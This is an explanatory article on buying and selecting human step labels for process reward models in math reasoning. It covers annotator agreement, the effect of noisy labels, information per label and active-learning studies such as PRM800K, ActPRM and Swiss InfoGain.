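High agreement doesn't prove that labels are accurate. Suppose a proof omits a case, and each annotator has a 60% chance of noticing. Two annotators working independently will both notice 36% of the time and both miss it 16% of the time. They therefore agree 52% of the time, and almost a third of those agreements are on the wrong label. If the error is instead a blatant arithmetic mistake that each catches 98% of the time, they agree 96% of the time, and the label they agree on is almost always right. A project can therefore raise its agreement rate just by giving annotators easier solutions.

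Adding more annotators doesn't always help either, because a majority vote improves the labels only for mistakes that most annotators would find on their own. If three people each have a 60% chance of noticing the missing case, a majority vote catches it 65% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the vote catches it only 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

ProcessBench contains direct evidence of shared mistakes. In under 1% of cases, the annotators' agreed verdict was that every step was right, although the final answer didn't match the reference answer. Unless the reference was wrong, at least three people had missed the same error. Most of these cases were olympiad problems. Zheng and colleagues removed them, but could detect them only by comparing final answers. That check can't detect an error that annotators miss in a solution with the right final answer, so the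 true rate of shared mistakes is probably higher.

An annotator may also see a fault where the researchers see none. Uesato and colleagues published five randomly chosen solutions that had the right answer but that an annotator had marked as faulty. They disagreed with one of the five labels, where the annotator had objected to a blank line before the final answer. In another of the five, the marked step correctly gives the cost of 60 cookies at $0.10 each as $6. The only visible fault is in the calculator expression in that line, where 0.10 has become 0.1000000000000002. Whether that is a "major mistake" depends on how literally the annotator reads the definition. Five solutions are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the annotators who labeled them had passed the screening test.

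The tests favour clear cases. DeepMind's candidates saw only solutions on which three researchers agreed, so the test couldn't measure how they would handle solutions that divided the researchers. Discarding disputed solutions also tilts the finished dataset towards clear cases. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but many of the discarded solutions are the subtle ones. This is reasonable for a test like ProcessBench, where a wrong label would be worse than a missing solution. The loss matters more to a developer who wants a reward model that can catch subtle errors.

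### What wrong labels do to a PRM

Lee and colleagues deliberately added errors to PRM800K to measure how much damage wrong labels cause. They varied the share of solutions they tampered with and the probability of flipping each step label in those solutions from correct to incorrect or the reverse. For example, tampering with half the solutions and flipping each of their labels with a probability of 20% would make 10% of all the labels wrong.

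Even small error rates in step labels affect many solutions. If each label in a ten-step solution has a 10% chance of being flipped, there is only a 35% chance that none of the labels is flipped.

Lee and colleagues then trained two kinds of PRM on the altered labels. A classifier PRM reads a solution and outputs a score for each step. A generative PRM writes out its reasoning about the steps before judging each one. They built both kinds from models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested whether each PRM could identify which GSM8K solutions had the right final answer. The classifier PRMs were highly sensitive to the flipped labels, and the generative PRMs were less sensitive.

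Lee and colleagues connect the second result with earlier findings that a language model can memorise random wrong labels in mathematics without losing much of its general ability. Their filtering of the training data may also have helped. They had a language model write the sample reasoning for the generative PRMs, and kept a sample only if its verdicts matched the step labels. If they flipped the labels before this stage, they would have discarded any sample that correctly judged a step with a flipped label.

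OpenAI trained a classifier PRM on PRM800K, so the sensitivity of such models is a concern for anyone buying human labels. The original labels seem to have been good enough, though. When Lee and colleagues trained on them unaltered, the classifier PRM generally beat a classifier ORM on mathematics. The ORM's labels came from the same human judgements but recorded only whether annotators had accepted every step, so information about where the mistake occurred helped despite any annotator errors.

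There is also a mathematical reason to expect PRMs to suffer from noise, particularly on long solutions. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, the logarithm of the score is a sum with one term per step, and the errors in those terms accumulate. Lee and colleagues prove that, if each step contributes an error with average variance σ² and the errors are independent, the expected squared error after T steps is at least

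σ² × T

This minimum is four times as large for a 20-step solution as for a 5-step one. It is lower if errors in neighbouring steps partly cancel, but it still grows in proportion to length unless they cancel almost completely. Better labels can reduce σ² but can't remove the dependence on T.

For ORMs, by contrast, Lee and colleagues derive a limit that doesn't depend on solution length. This half of their argument is weaker because they assume that the random part of an ORM's error has a fixed maximum however long the solution is. They have some experimental support, since PRMs lost more accuracy than ORMs as solutions got longer on questions from 14 subjects. But a language model supplied the step labels in that test, and its mistakes may have contributed to the result. They recommend a classifier PRM when solutions are short and labels are clean, and an ORM when labels are very noisy.

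The flipping experiment is an imperfect guide to human error because annotators don't make mistakes at random. A random flip is as likely to change the label on 4 × 12 = 48 as the label on a gap in a proof, while a person will almost always label the multiplication correctly and may well miss the gap. Random errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset, since most of the labels on similar steps are right. But if most annotators make the same mistake, such as overlooking missing cases, a PRM trained on their labels will learn to accept proofs with missing cases, and buying more labels from the same people won't correct it.

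## Why labelling a solution with an obvious error teaches little

Even a perfectly accurate label can be a waste of money. If a PRM already gives the line "48 − 18 = 40" a very low score, an annotator who marks it incorrect adds almost nothing that the developer couldn't have read off the score. Lightman and colleagues chose which solutions to show their annotators on this basis. Their argument takes only a few sentences in the paper. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

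1. Annotators' time is limited, so an hour spent on one solution is an hour lost to another.
2. A label is worth the improvement it makes in the reward model.
3. If a solution contains an obvious error, the reward model already gives the faulty step a low score.
4. A label on that step therefore changes the reward model very little, and the annotator should have looked at something else.

The cost of step labels is reason enough to accept premise 1. Premise 2 fits the way PRMs learn because, as with preference comparisons, a label has less effect if the model already predicted it well. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training formula. Under that formula, an "incorrect" label pushes a step's score about 32 times as hard when the PRM gave the step 0.95 as when it gave 0.03.

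Premise 3 depends on what "obvious" means. A person sees the nonsense in the face-mask solution at once, but a PRM with little training may score it highly. Lightman and colleagues judge a solution by whether it is likely to fool their current best reward model, however it looks to a person. An error is then obvious if the PRM gives the solution a low score, which makes premise 3 true by definition.

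### A wrong answer with a high score

Lightman and colleagues therefore looked for convincing wrong-answer solutions. They note that the PRM must be mistaken about at least one step in each. A wrong final answer means that at least one step is wrong. The solution's score is the product of its step scores, which are all between 0 and 1, so no step can score lower than the whole solution. If a wrong-answer solution scores 0.90, its wrong step must score at least 0.90.

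A low score on a wrong answer doesn't prove that the PRM made a mistake. The pencil solution scored about 0.06 because the PRM gave the faulty subtraction 0.10, which is roughly right.

The proof fails if the program that checks final answers makes a mistake. It may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, or the reference answer may be wrong. The PRM's high score was then correct, and the annotator spends time confirming it. Selecting solutions with high scores also makes these cases more common among the solutions annotators see. Suppose a model writes 500 correct and 500 incorrect solutions, and the program rejects all the incorrect ones and 5 of the correct ones. About 1% of the rejected solutions are correct. But if the PRM gives high scores to 4 of those 5 and to 25 of the incorrect ones, 14% of the solutions that reach annotators are correct. With a better PRM that gives high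 scores to only 5 incorrect solutions, the share rises to 44%.

In the main phase of the PRM800K project, 13.2% of the labelled solutions were correct. Researchers had added some of these on purpose, so the share included because of checking errors must be smaller.

### Bits per label

Once a program has shown that an eight-step solution is wrong, the annotator adds only the location of the first error. Entropy measures how uncertain that location is:

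H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the first error is in step i. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes entropy as a common measure for deciding what to label next.

Suppose, for illustration, that the PRM puts 97% probability on one step and spreads the remaining 3% evenly over the other seven. The label then carries about 0.28 bits on average. If all eight steps are equally likely, it carries 3 bits, as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions that each halve the number of candidates. Labelling the uncertain solution therefore yields more information per unit of time unless it takes more than about 11 times as long.

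That assumes a perfect annotator. If the annotator instead finds the right step in the uncertain solution only 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the other seven, about 1.72 bits of uncertainty remain after the label. The label then supplies 1.28 bits, and the break-even point falls to about 4.6 times the time needed to label the obvious error. At $30 an hour, a one-minute label on the obvious error costs 50 cents, or $1.79 a bit. A five-minute label on the uncertain solution costs 83 cents a bit if the annotator is perfect and $1.96 a bit if the annotator is right 70% of the time.

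The table shows that the result is sensitive to the PRM's confidence about the obvious error. The result also assumes that annotators always label that error correctly.

| PRM's probability for the likeliest step | Bits in the label | Break-even time, perfect annotator | Break-even time, 70% annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 | 4 times | 1.7 times |
| 97% | 0.28 | 11 times | 4.6 times |
| 99% | 0.11 | 28 times | 12 times |

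A developer can calculate these probabilities from the PRM's step scores. For example, the chance that the first error is in step 3 is the chance that steps 1 and 2 are correct times the chance that step 3 is wrong. For the pencil solution, with scores of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60 and an answer known to be wrong, the probabilities for the three steps are 2%, 94% and 4%. The label would carry 0.40 bits, out of a possible 1.58 for three steps. If a PRM gives each of eight steps 0.99, the solution scores 0.92, the first error is about equally likely to be in any step, and the label carries nearly the full 3 bits.

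Some convincing solutions leave less doubt about where the error is. Suppose the PRM gives seven steps 0.999 and the fourth step 0.90. The solution still scores 0.89, but once the developer knows that the answer is wrong, there is a 94% probability that the error is in the fourth step. An annotator who located the error would add only about half a bit of information. Yet labelling that step "incorrect" would change the PRM considerably, because the PRM had scored it at 0.90. If the scores are reliable, the developer could get most of the label's benefit by assigning it without an annotator.

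### Bits per minute

The break-even figures matter because solutions that are hard for a model often take a person longer to label. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that in most work on active learning, researchers count the labels they save and treat every label as equally expensive, even though the selected items tend to be difficult and ambiguous. It suggests that annotation time is probably the best measure of cost.

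Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok (2012), in *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop*, found that the benefit of active learning can depend on how annotation effort is measured. They were working on software for marking the names of people, places and organisations in text, and simulated active learning, in which a program picks the sentences its model is least sure about. This consistently beat random selection by a large margin when they measured effort in sentences. The margin shrank when they counted words instead, because most of the selection rules favoured longer sentences, and the savings vanished when they took the true cost of human annotation into account. Annotation times varied widely and were hard to predict, and Clancy and colleagues left active learning out of their software.

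The study used far simpler models than today's and tested only one task, so it doesn't show that selection is never worthwhile. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues did reduce the total cost of labelling parts of speech in English by choosing items according to their estimated benefit relative to estimated cost.

The same rule for step labels would be bits per expected minute. Reading takes up part of that time. If the first error is equally likely to be in any of eight steps, an annotator who stops there reads 4.5 steps on average. If the error is plainly in step 2, the annotator reads two. With equal time for each step, the uncertain solution takes 2.25 times as long, well within the 4.6 allowed by the example. The ratio could easily exceed that limit in a proof where the annotator has to work out which cases are missing. Lightman and colleagues estimated that their selection method was 2.6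 times as efficient, but they counted labels, which a large PRM supplied, so the gain in annotator minutes is unknown.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which a person comparing two options gathers evidence until it passes a threshold in favour of one. Strong preferences lead to fast, predictable choices, but a predictable choice contains little information, because someone who always picks B may prefer it moderately or overwhelmingly. The paper's formulas give the following values for this trade-off, relative to a pair with even odds.

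| Chance of the likelier choice | Decision time | Information in the choice | Information per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 88% | 76 | 42 | 55 |
| 98% | 48 | 7 | 15 |

In this model, the annotator decides the near-certain pair in half the time but supplies only 7% of the information. The annotator also has to read both answers, and adding the same reading time to every pair makes easy pairs yield even less information per minute relative to hard ones.

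Decision times can recover some of the missing information. Suppose an annotator always prefers B in two comparisons, but takes two seconds to decide one and six to decide the other, not counting reading time. The choices are the same, but under this model the quicker preference is about three times as strong. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times reduced mistakes in finding the best option, mainly when preferences were strong.

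Response times are hard to interpret because some annotators are faster than others and long answers take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar decisions, such as those made by one annotator. A model trained this way needed 61% to 83% as much data to match one trained on choices alone. The times were simulated, though, and a real annotator may also answer quickly out of carelessness.

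### Uncertainty that labels can't remove

A PRM might score a step 0.5 because its training data included few similar steps. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more labels should reduce it. But the step may also be ambiguous, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. For instance, two careful people following OpenAI's instructions may disagree about whether the arithmetic in a line is too hard to verify. If half of all careful annotators would accept the line, a score of 0.5 is already as accurate as possible.

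Both steps have an entropy of one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no label, so entropy doesn't distinguish between them. A developer who selects steps by entropy alone will keep paying for labels on disputed ones.

One way to separate them is to train several versions of the PRM and see whether they disagree. Suppose two versions give a step 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's own score has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits estimates how much the PRM could learn from a label. If both versions give 0.5, the difference is zero. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes this standard calculation, but *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) warns that the estimate can be a highly inaccurate guide to how much uncertainty more data would remove.

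Duan and colleagues built a PRM with many output layers on one shared language model. They requested labels for a solution if the layers' average score for some step was too close to the middle, which they treat as aleatoric uncertainty, or if the layers' scores differed too much, which they treat as epistemic. They checked only the steps up to the first one the PRM rejected. Using both tests worked better than using either alone. The test for middling averages probably helped because the layers share the language model's gaps, so they can all give a score of 0.6 to a step that more training would settle. If middling averages came only from ambiguous steps, labels on them should have been wasted.

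Their rule would also skip many convincing solutions with wrong answers. If all the layers give every step a score of 0.99, the PRM isn't uncertain in either sense. Only the final-answer check reveals the mistake, because it doesn't depend on the PRM.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what the developer can change. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates uncertainty that more data of the same kind can remove from uncertainty that only a different source of data can remove. If the instructions don't specify how to label a true statement after a mistake, more labels will reproduce the confusion, but adding a sentence to the instructions could end it. If all the annotators share a mistake, correcting it takes a different expert. Lightman and colleagues had a neutral label for steps that stayed ambiguous, which let them decide later how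 to count those steps.

### Informative labels that don't help

A label can resolve uncertainty without improving the PRM's predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues give an extreme mathematical example in which a model gains unlimited information about its parameters but none about the predictions it is needed for. They also found that, in practice, when they selected items for what the labels would reveal about the parameters, a larger pool of candidates led to worse accuracy, because it contained more of the obscure items that this method tends to select. They recommend choosing labels that reduce uncertainty about predictions on the inputs the model will face in use.

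Convincing wrong-answer solutions do well by this standard. In best-of-N, a wrong solution causes harm only if it outscores every right one. Lowering the pencil solution's score from 0.06 to 0.03 will almost never change which solution wins, but lowering a wrong solution's score from 0.95 to 0.40 often will. This effect on the PRM's choices is perhaps a better reason to label convincing wrong solutions than the number of bits.

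In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure the value of a label by how much it changes the training signal. They study a method that treats a model's most common answer to a problem as correct, and ask when it is worth paying for the true answer. Suppose the model writes eight solutions, of which five end in 12 and three in 15. Training would reward the five that end in 12. If 12 is correct, the true answer changes nothing and the measure is 0. If 15 is correct, all the rewards are reversed and the measure is 5.7. If neither is correct, the measure is 2.8, because the five solutions lose their reward but no others gain one. Correcting the answers that scored highest on this measure improved the model more than correcting those chosen by the other methods they compared. But calculating the measure requires the true answer, so in practice they had to predict it.

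Preference comparisons provide the strongest evidence against simply labelling whatever is uncertain. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared ways of choosing which two answers to send to a language-model judge. They then trained a chatbot directly on the chosen pairs. Its average test score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.016 with the most uncertain pairs, 0.046 with random pairs and 0.120 with pairs that could plausibly differ greatly in quality. They think large differences give a clearer training signal than ambiguous comparisons between two strong answers.

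The case against uncertain pairs is weaker for reward models. Uncertain pairs raised the score on a reward model test by 0.297 and random pairs raised it by 0.278, a difference just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues consider meaningful. Pairs with a large plausible difference again did best, at 0.339. A close call or high entropy therefore doesn't guarantee a useful label. A convincing solution with a wrong answer differs from a close call between two good answers because it contains a definite error.

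### Weak PRMs, subtle errors and too many wrong solutions

Early in a project, a PRM may miss errors that are obvious to people. Labels on those errors then teach it a lot, and annotators can supply them quickly and accurately. This is compatible with the argument, because a solution whose obvious error the current PRM misses gets a high score and so reaches the annotators. OpenAI also retrained its PRM between rounds of labelling, so the set of convincing solutions changed as the PRM improved.

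A weak model does more harm when nothing external corrects its mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on their own most common answers improved at first and then deteriorated sharply. When those answers were wrong, training rewarded them anyway, which made the most common answers less accurate, so further training rewarded more wrong answers. When the researchers left out problems where the most common answer was wrong, performance remained stable. Checking final answers against known ones protects a PRM in a similar way.

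A search for high-scoring wrong answers won't find cases where a PRM wrongly rejects a sound but unusual step. The developer could also look for low-scoring solutions with right answers, but these are weaker evidence that the PRM made a mistake, since a model sometimes reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Neither search is possible for proofs with no final answer.

Some errors are hard for both the PRM and the annotator to find. In the eight-step example, if the annotator finds the error only 37% of the time, the label carries no more information than one on the obvious error, even if both take equally long. The best solutions to label are therefore those the PRM misjudges but the annotator can judge correctly. OpenAI's practice of giving annotators the correct final answer should help them do this.

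Selecting wrong solutions also skews the dataset. An ORM trained on it would get the label "incorrect" for nearly every solution, and Lightman and colleagues say that training one only on PRM800K solutions would be problematic for this reason. The skew affects a PRM less because most steps in a wrong solution are correct. In the main phase of the project, 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, although few of the solutions were.

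Even so, a PRM needs some right solutions. When annotators stop at the first error, the last step of a wrong solution is either unlabelled or labelled "incorrect". A PRM trained only on such solutions would have no examples of a correct final step, and might learn to give a low score to any line that states an answer. In their smaller experiments, Lightman and colleagues chose 80% of the solutions from the most convincing wrong ones and the other 20% from the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong.

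## What happened when annotators were shown selected solutions

OpenAI's annotators began labelling convincing wrong-answer solutions only after phase 1 of the PRM800K project. In phase 1, they judged alternative next steps, and each solution continued from an acceptable one. Solutions built this way tend to end correctly, and 85.1% of these did.

OpenAI dropped this method because it took up so much of the annotators' time. Percentages published by Lightman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many labels it used per solution. Solutions with a correct ending made up 85.1% of phase 1, 13.2% of phase 2 and 14.2% of the two together, so phase 1 must have supplied about 1.4% of the solutions. It supplied about 5% of the labels, or nearly 40 per solution, compared with about 10 in phase 2. This is partly because annotators in phase 1 judged several options at each point.

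| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all labels | 5% | 95% |
| Solutions that ended correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Labelled steps that were correct | 58.6% | 74.1% |
| Labels per solution (estimated) | about 40 | about 10 |

Phase 2 ran for ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote many complete solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and the current PRM ranked the solutions. Annotators received the highest-ranked solutions with wrong answers and labelled each up to its first mistake. The researchers then retrained the PRM with the latest labels, so the next round selected wrong solutions that the new version ranked highly.

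The researchers tried two ways of applying the ranking. One took the top few solutions to each problem, which spreads annotators' time evenly. The other took the top few thousand across the whole dataset, which concentrates their time on problems where the PRM does badly and may leave others with no labels. Comparing the two with real annotators would have cost too much, so nobody knows which worked better.

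The finished PRM's mistakes give an idea of what a convincing wrong answer looks like. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model's solution counted 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes and five ways to swap balls of the same colour, one for each colour, which gives 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. The PRM accepted the faulty step. It caught a cruder mistake in a problem about average test scores, where a model changed 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 to 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100.

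Annotators in phase 2 stopped at the first mistake, so a solution with ten labels could have at most one step labeled incorrect. Errors therefore account for at most about a tenth of the labels, and the other steps not counted as correct were presumably neutral. A convincing solution also has high scores on all its steps, so most of an annotator's labels agreed with the PRM's predictions. Nearly all the correction came from the single label on the mistake, and the annotator had to read all the earlier steps to find that mistake.

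### Where the 2.6-fold estimate comes from

To find out whether the selection was worth the trouble, Lightman and colleagues needed to train the same kind of PRM on selected solutions and on random ones. They couldn't afford human labels for both, so they simulated the comparison with smaller models:

1. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution to each problem.
2. The selector scored 1,000 solutions to each problem.
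3. For a training set with N solutions per problem, they took 80% from the highest-scoring wrong answers and 20% from the highest-scoring solutions that remained. With N = 50, that means 40 and 10.
4. The large PRM, trained on PRM800K, labelled these solutions in place of annotators. It marked a step as incorrect if it saw more than a 20% chance that the step deserved a negative label, and it stopped at the first such step.
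5. They trained a new small PRM on the labels and tested it with best-of-500.
6. They repeated this with training sets of different sizes, fitted a line through the results, and compared its slope with the slope for randomly chosen solutions.

They estimated from the two slopes that the selected solutions were about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random ones. At that rate, the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K's training set would have been worth about 195,000 random ones.

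A ratio of slopes translates directly into a saving only if accuracy rises linearly with training set size. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the size, the saving depends on how large the set already is. The figure of 2.6 is therefore best treated as a rough average over the sizes tested, which went up to 200 solutions per problem.

### What the simulation left out

The large PRM labels convincing solutions as quickly as clumsy ones, but a person may take longer on the convincing ones. If the selected solutions took an annotator 1.5 times as long as random ones, the gain per hour would shrink from a factor of 2.6 to about 1.7. If they took 2.6 times as long, there would be no gain.

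The simulation also paired a weak selector with a much stronger labeller. The small models were pretrained with about 200 times less compute than the large ones, so the large PRM would often have detected mistakes that the selector missed. OpenAI's annotators had a harder job because they were checking wrong solutions that the large PRM had rated highly. Some of them would surely miss Bob's second ball. The simulation doesn't include those human errors, but its labels were wrong wherever the large PRM also missed a mistake.

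Two results were disappointing even within the simulation. The largest selected training set, with 200 solutions per problem, performed slightly below the trend. Lightman and colleagues think this is because 200 is a fifth of the 1,000 candidates, so the selector had less choice and the selected solutions were less varied. They also tried retraining the selector as labels came in. The process was unstable for reasons they couldn't find, and the resulting PRMs were no better than those trained with a fixed selector.

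That second result raises doubts about how PRM800K was collected, because OpenAI retrained the selector between rounds of annotation. Retraining may well have worked better with large models and human labels, and the researchers still expected some form of it to help. But their evidence supports choosing convincing wrong answers once, with a fixed selector, not the ten-round cycle that produced the dataset.

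### Choosing problems instead of solutions

A year earlier, DeepMind had used a simpler rule that needed no PRM. Uesato and colleagues had their model answer each training problem many times and took the most common answer. They sent three of the model's solutions to annotators if that answer was wrong and skipped the problem if it was right. After cleaning the data, they had 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels.

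The rule selects problems the model tends to get wrong but doesn't assess the individual solutions. Some of the three solutions may contain blatant errors, and one may even be right, since the most common answer can be wrong while others are right. The rule can be used from the start, before there is a PRM good enough to rate how convincing a solution is. The researchers adopted it to make the most of their annotation budget and didn't label a random set of problems for comparison, so its benefit is unknown.

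### Half the labels for the same score

Duan and colleagues compared selected solutions with random ones, using labels from a language model instead of human annotators. Their system, ActPRM, selects a solution for labelling when its output layers give a step a middling score or differing scores. A reasoning model called QwQ-32B labelled 100,000 solutions to different mathematics problems, and ActPRM selected which of those labels to use. They tested the resulting process reward model (PRM) on ProcessBench, with a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a PRM both finds mistakes and accepts sound solutions.

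A PRM trained on all 100,000 labels scored 0.673. ActPRM reached the same score with half the labels, 3.3% ahead of a PRM trained on a random half, and scored 0.680 with 62.5% of them. Duan and colleagues chose the two cut-offs for uncertainty by trying a dozen combinations on the same test, which slightly inflates the best combination's score. But most of the other combinations also beat random selection, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky setting.

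They then ran ActPRM on 1,061,763 unlabelled solutions. It was confident about 47% of them, and QwQ-32B labelled the other 563,030. (The paper's abstract gives the share retained as 60%, but the counts work out to 53%.) Training on these labelled solutions raised the score to 0.750, higher than any earlier PRM of similar size. To check that the gain didn't come only from the quality of the pool, they compared training on 256,000 of the selected solutions with training on 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool. The selected set did consistently better. The contrast was weaker than it could have been, because about half of the random set would have been selected too.

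The paper also estimates how many tokens, or word fragments, a language model had to generate to label each dataset. It compares ActPRM with two other PRMs trained on machine labels, UniversalPRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

| PRM | Solutions labelled | Tokens per solution | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActPRM | 624,000 | 1,920 | 1.2 billion |
| UniversalPRM | 690,000 | 7,688 | 5.3 billion |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 860,000 | 24,036 | 20.7 billion |

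Labelling the data for ActPRM took about 6% as many tokens as for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but selection explains little of that gap. ActPRM used 27% fewer labelled solutions, and each took 92% fewer tokens to label. QwQ-32B read each ActPRM solution once, whereas labelling the Qwen dataset also required a model to finish each solution eight times from every step to see how often it reached the right answer. Selection left 498,733 solutions unlabelled, and labelling them would have taken roughly another billion tokens.

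A buyer of human labels would care most about the first experiment, in which half the labels were enough. Whether that result holds for human annotators depends on how well they label the uncertain half. QwQ-32B, with a ProcessBench score of 0.816, is much better at finding mistakes than the PRMs trained on its labels, so it could correctly label many of the cases where ActPRM was uncertain.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

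In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) had human experts label solutions to train a verifier, a language model that reads a solution, explains its judgement and identifies the first wrong step. Recent models write long reasoning full of false starts, so another model first condensed each solution to the steps that led to the answer. This spares the annotator a lot of reading, but a bad summary can create a gap in the reasoning that wasn't in the original. When experts reviewed 50 solutions that the verifier had rejected in a separate dataset, they found that two were sound but poorly summarised.

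The verifier judged each solution several times, and the solution's consistency score was the share of verdicts that matched the most common one. For example, if five of eight verdicts put the first mistake at step 4, two put it at step 6 and one finds no mistake, the score is 5/8. The researchers sent solutions with low scores to the experts and trained the next version of the verifier on the experts' labels. After several rounds they had more than 40,000 expert annotations.

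Consistency doesn't reveal mistakes that the verifier makes every time, so Wu and colleagues added a small share of high-consistency solutions to each round. For the final stage of training, they also removed obvious errors and cases so ambiguous that even experts struggled with them.

On their own test, without access to reference answers, the verifier found the exact position of the first mistake, or correctly found none, in 71.9% of solutions. The starting model scored 61.7%, and two intermediate versions scored 60.9% and 64.4%. On ProcessBench the gain was smaller, from 75.8% to 80.9%, and several larger models that weren't trained on the experts' labels scored higher. The later versions also had more labels and more training, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from choosing uncertain cases.

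In a study of hate speech, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared selected examples with random ones, using human labels. Crowd workers judged whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on up to 530 of these labels, starting with 30 and adding 50 at a time. They tried four selection rules. Two picked comments the classifier was unsure about, and two picked comments that differed from one another. Over ten repetitions of each run, no rule reliably beat random choice.

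The task is very different from checking proofs, and a language model had already removed the comments that weren't about immigration, so even a random comment was likely to be useful. The labels were also noisy. Annotators mostly agreed on whether a comment referred to immigrants, but agreed much less on whether it was hostile. A rule that selects uncertain comments will tend to select the ones people disagree about.

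### Choosing which answers to compare

Preference comparisons usually have no known answer that would reveal a mistake, so a selection rule has to rely on the reward model's own scores or uncertainty. Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested one such rule in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the paper that established this kind of training. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. They trained several reward models and chose the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

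Results with language models looked better. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reports reaching high performance with far fewer comparisons than usual. Its best method used the reward model's uncertainty to sample two plausible sets of scores, then compared the top answer under each, so both answers had some chance of being the best available. But in the same paper, some rules that used uncertainty worked much better than others, so knowing where a reward model's scores are uncertain isn't enough to choose good pairs.

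Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrowed from chess. In a Swiss tournament, players meet opponents with similar results so far. Their version, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items in rounds and favours pairs with a high value of

p × (1 − p)

where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. An even match has a value of 0.25. If one item is expected to win 90% of the time, the value drops to 0.09.

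The test of Swiss InfoGain used 100 simulated items with hidden scores and measured how well the estimated scores matched the hidden ones. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average to reach a match that random pairs reached only after more than 17,500. This is a sevenfold reduction, but the setting suited the method. The items had no content, so a comparison gave information only about the two items in it and, indirectly, about the other items they had been compared with. A real reward model learns from one pair of answers about many others, because it can use what the answers have in common. The test also involved no human annotators, and a real project would have to wait for them to finish each round before choosing the next pairs.

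Favouring even matches can also select pairs of answers that mean the same thing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. Two of its answers were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." An annotator might pick either, so p is close to 0.5 and the pair would be favoured, but the choice teaches nothing. The paper's own rule instead picked "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice shows which sentiment the annotator thinks is correct.

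Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, tells such pairs apart by how much a reward model's predictions disagree. The reward model has 100 small output networks, each of which rates answers separately. The language model writes 16 answers to a prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs, and the system picks the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the new method matched a standard method that used 200,000. Selecting which pairs to show annotators accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction. The standard method collected all its comparisons from the original model before training began, while the new one updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts. A version with the same frequent updates but random pairs also did much better than the standard method, and selection improved results further.

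Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. This assumes that the standard method's curve, which they measured up to about 200,000 comparisons, keeps its shape up to a billion. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced human annotators in both training and the final test. The simulated choices included some randomness, but not the errors people make when they are bored or misread a question.

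### When random pairs did as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The model wrote new answers during training, and an automatic judge picked the better ones. Their active rule first selected the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers that the model itself rated furthest apart in quality. The random rule used the same number of labels.

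The table shows results for three small models trained to avoid harmful answers, averaged over three runs. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model to the version before DPO. The last two columns show the change in accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests, in percentage points.

| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
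|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 86% | 79% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | Gemma 2B | 69% | 65% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 74% | 97% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3 1.7B | 98% | 97% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |

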